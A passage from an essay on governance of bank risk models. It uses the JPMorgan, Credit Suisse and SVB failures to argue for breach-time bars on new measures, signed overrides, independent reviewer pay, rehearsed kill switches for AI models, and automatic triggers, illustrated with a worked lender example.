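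Fairly good evidence shows that banks respond to penalties of this kind, though not always by improving their models. Begley and colleagues found a jump in exceptions just past the first penalty threshold. This fits, since the large first step gives a bank with four exceptions a strong reason to be careful and a bank with five a weaker one. Supervisors also softened the penalty in March 2020, when it would have applied to many banks at once. A bank that expects them to do this in every crisis will take the penalty less seriously beforehand.

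For a language model, an equivalent would be a spending or volume limit that tightens with each error a reviewer confirms. The bank would need someone other than the model's owner to count the errors.

### No new ruler during a breach

JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* records that managers temporarily raised the bank-wide VaR limit "in anticipation of lower VaR" from the new model. A rule that only the old measure counts while a limit is in breach would have prevented this. The CIO would have stayed in breach, and its managers would have had to sell positions or openly ask for permission to take more risk. The same rule would have applied to Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption about its depositors and Credit Suisse's milder stress scenario.

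The rule's drawback is that if the old measure overstates risk by 40%, traders with a $100 million limit can take only about $71 million of real risk until the breach is over. They can still request a higher limit, which somebody has to sign for.

A challenge arrangement would also need to define "change" broadly. JPMorgan later told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had no model change to disclose, because it had made only an "interim change" and reversed it before its May filing (Better Markets, *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, 2013). Credit Suisse moved Archegos's swaps to a subsidiary with a higher risk tolerance. The definition should therefore cover anything that lowers the measured risk without reducing the risk itself.

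Telling a supervisor about a model change is not enough. JPMorgan told the OCC in advance that the new model would lower the CIO's VaR by 44%, and the OCC raised no concerns, according to the Senate subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

A bank eventually has to adopt a new measure, and the safest way is to run it alongside the old one for a while. The Basel Committee requires a year of test results before a supervisor approves a trading model. If a vendor replaces its language model every few months, a month of running both versions on the bank's own cases is more realistic, provided the vendor keeps both available and the bank pays for both.

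A bank that runs two models still has to decide what to do when they disagree. In early 2012 JPMorgan's comprehensive risk measure rose sharply while its new VaR model showed nothing wrong. The head of the office that built the measure explained that the bank's Chief Investment Office had added $33 billion of credit derivatives in seven weeks. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, told regulators in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013) that heeding this warning would have prevented the disastrous trades of late March. He also asked them to reconsider letting banks use different VaR models for different purposes, because it confuses everyone. Both points are fair, so a bank that runs two models should decide beforehand that the more cautious one governs until somebody outside the business has explained the gap.

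### A veto, or an override that somebody signs

JPMorgan's reviewers had a veto and approved the model anyway. A reviewer who finds a veto too drastic to use against a powerful business will approve the model with conditions. The alternative is to let a senior executive overrule the reviewer, but only in writing and by name. The executive would give the reason and state what evidence would prove the decision wrong, and the override would expire after perhaps 30 days.

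A recorded override seems better than a veto for most models. The reviewer only has to object, which takes less courage than stopping a launch, and the person who gains from going ahead can no longer spread the blame across a committee. OpenAI's chief executive can already decide without its Safety Advisory Group, so a recorded override there would mainly add a reason and an expiry date. A veto still makes sense where the damage would be irreversible.

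A record of overrides can miss pressure put on reviewers before they formally object. S&P's head of surveillance agreed in writing after a committee had narrowed her warning, so no override would have appeared in the file. If a bank's reviewers go a whole year without changing a model or being overruled, someone should ask them privately why.

### Pay and reporting lines

The Federal Reserve and its partners say banks should manage conflicting incentives between developers and validators, but they don't specify how. The invented reviewer who stood to lose $20,000 by blocking a model illustrates roughly how much to reduce such a loss. She would block at a 2% chance of failure, as the bank would, if blocking cost her only about $800, which is 2% of what a failure costs her on average. If blocking cost her nothing, she would block almost every model.

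The reviewer's bonus should not depend on the launch, but an unjustified delay should still count a little against her. Her manager also needs to be outside the business and senior enough to protect her. In ProSight's survey, the share of model risk teams that report to the chief or deputy chief risk officer fell from 61% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, while more reported to the heads of enterprise or operational risk. Teams under those heads are still formally independent, but their manager may have less influence in a dispute with the head of trading.

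Credit Suisse's credit risk department was separate from the business but still adopted the business's arguments. Separate pay and reporting lines remove one reason for reviewers to give way, but reviewers still want to get on with their colleagues.

### Being able to switch the model off

A reviewer who correctly objects to a model may still be overruled if the bank can't operate without it. In the first half of 2026, the software company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bankers where their bank was least prepared on AI risk, and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The headline figure in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* combines them with the 38% who chose regulatory reporting of failures, but neither group said that its bank had no kill switch.

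Building an off switch for an AI model is easier than preparing to use it. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a bank needs to rehearse who has the authority to use the switch, what triggers it and what takes over. Sultan Meghji, formerly the FDIC's chief innovation officer, warned that pulling an AI system out of payments or fraud screening without a fallback is itself an incident. He recommended slowing the system first, then restricting it, then adding human approval, and stopping it only as a last resort. He also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. No committee could have met in time, so the first steps have to be automatic for fast systems.

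A lender can rehearse switching off a model simply by counting the staff needed to replace it. Suppose it gets 1,000 applications a month and an underwriter needs 45 minutes for each. Replacing the scorecard would take five underwriters. If the lender employs only two, it would have to turn most applicants away, so its managers will resist switching the scorecard off however strong the evidence against it. An older, simpler scorecard could fill the gap if someone maintains it. The Basel Committee took this approach with trading models, redesigning its standard formula as a "credible fallback", in the words of Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*. The OCC's November framework mentions, but does not require, testing suspension and recovery for the more consequential uses, according to Morrison Foerster's summary.

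A bank that uses a vendor's model also needs notice of changes and faults. A useful contract would require the vendor to give 30 days' warning of any new version, access to both versions during that time, and prompt reports of faults. Most banks have little power to insist on such terms. In ProSight's survey, 96% of respondents said their bank had ended no vendor relationship over model risk in the past three years, and 2% thought vendors explained their black-box components well. A vendor can also call a big change a minor update. The bank's own daily check on a fixed set of payslips is therefore worth having under any contract.

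Outside reviewers can help challenge a deployed model if they are free to choose their questions. The OCC could ask JPMorgan anything and still missed the VaR change, so someone must also be required to answer the reviewers in writing by a set date. Good outside reviewers are expensive and scarce, and a company that selects its own can choose agreeable ones or limit what they review.

### How much of this rests on evidence?

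No bank seems to have tested any of these arrangements in an experiment. The best statistical support is for giving risk staff pay and seniority of their own. Ellul and Yerramilli found smaller losses at banks that did this, although a cautious board could explain both the arrangement and the smaller losses. Penalties have the next best support, with good evidence that they change behaviour but less that they improve models.

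The Basel rules include expiring approvals, which shows that such approvals are practicable but not that they prevent losses. The case for barring a new measure during a breach rests on three well-documented failures in which a bar would clearly have changed what happened next. However, all three banks failed badly, and nobody has counted the banks that were right to change a measure during a breach. The same cases give similar support for triggers, though March 2020 is a warning about them. The evidence on parallel running comes from one case, JPMorgan, where the results were mixed.

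Signed overrides and vendor notice rest on argument. So does the fallback, although the Knight Capital case makes that argument easy to accept.

### The lender's year

The consumer lender that makes 700 one-year loans a month can show how these arrangements work together. Suppose a slump begins in March but is spread across so many small employers that no layoff notice reaches the level set in the lender's register of assumptions. Normally, 28 of a month's 700 borrowers (4%) fall 30 days behind within three months, and the alarm level is 37. In early July (month 7), the reviewer has the figures for March's loans, and 42 borrowers have fallen 30 days behind.

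The head of lending could be right that this is noise. If the true rate is still 4%, a count of 42 or more would turn up by chance in about one month in 145, so a year of monthly checks would have an 8% chance of producing at least one. But a count of 42 is 24 times as likely at a true rate of 6% as at 4%. If the lender had put the chance of a rise to 6% at 5% beforehand, it should now put it at 56%.

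Whether that is enough depends on what the lender would do in response. The riskiest fifth of its borrowers take 140 loans a month. Suppose each loan earns the lender $100 if the scorecard is right and loses $150 if defaults have risen by half. Pausing these loans for a month costs $14,000 if the alarm is false, and continuing them costs $21,000 if it is real. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is above 40%.

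| | Weak arrangement | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| First response in July | The reviewer emails the head of lending | Loans to the riskiest fifth stop within two working days |
| Who decides what happens next | The head of lending | The chief risk officer, who has no lending target |
| By when | No date | 10 August |
| On what evidence | Whatever either side brings | The count for April's loans, and a check for payment-processing faults |
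| If nobody decides | The scorecard stays in use | The pause continues |

Under the weak arrangement, the head of lending asks for another few months of data, which sounds reasonable. In September he introduces payment holidays, and the late-payment figures improve. The reviewer notes her concern in the minutes. By the end of December, the riskiest loans made since July have cost the lender about $126,000, most of which it can't yet see. The 12-month default data resolve the question the following April, when the loss is $210,000.

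Under the strong arrangement, the count for April's loans arrives in early August and shows 41 borrowers behind. If the two months are independent, the chance of a real change is now 95%. The chief risk officer keeps the pause, raises the default forecasts for everyone else and lets the scorecard's approval lapse at the end of October unless a recalibrated version passes. The head of lending can still offer payment holidays, but the lender counts anyone who takes one as late until the alarm is over. If he disagrees, he can ask the chief executive to sign an override, which the board will read.

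The strong arrangement would also have handled a false alarm. If the August count had been 29, the pause would have ended after a month and cost $14,000. But if the true rate is 6%, there is about a 19% chance that the second count falls below 37 and the lender reopens too soon.

### Objections

The lender's alarm will often be false. At a level of 37, it goes off in about one normal month in 18, so roughly half of the years without a real change will have at least one false alarm. At $14,000 each, false alarms cost an average of about $9,000 a year. A real change costs $210,000 if the lender doesn't act until the defaults arrive. On these figures, the trigger pays for itself if such changes happen more than about once every twenty years. A trigger that stopped all lending would be much harder to justify, because most of the lender's loans are still profitable at a 3% default rate.

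The objection that oversight causes delay applies more to long reviews before launch than to these arrangements. Good triggers might even let a bank launch sooner. The 2026 guidance suggests limits on use or closer monitoring when a model goes live before its validation is finished. A reviewer can accept such an early launch more easily if she knows the limits will tighten automatically when something goes wrong.

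Bankers have long worried about losing useful models. After the Basel Committee published its new trading rules in 2016, Markets Media reported concern that many desks would have to use the costlier standard formula. Counting exceptions shouldn't cause this in normal times, since a correct model has only about a one in 500,000 chance of having more than 12 in a year. But in a panic, many models fail together, and forced sales then make the panic worse. This is a serious argument against triggers that force sales, but it hardly applies to triggers that only stop a bank from adding risk. Such a trigger would have been enough at JPMorgan, where the traders tripled the portfolio after the first breach.

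The last worry is that more rules will lead reviewers to complete the paperwork without examining the models closely. This has already happened to some extent, if banks are right about the time they spend on unimportant models. Each of these arrangements adds a form to fill in, and a reviewer with forty expiring approvals will renew most of them without much thought. A bank can reduce this risk by applying the full set of arrangements to a few dozen models and using simple monitoring for the rest. Nearly a third of the banks in ProSight's survey already exempt their lowest-risk models from validation on a fixed schedule. A bank can also test its reviewers by planting 20 known faults in copies of its models each year. If they find only four, the bank has a problem with the quality of its reviews, even if every review was completed.
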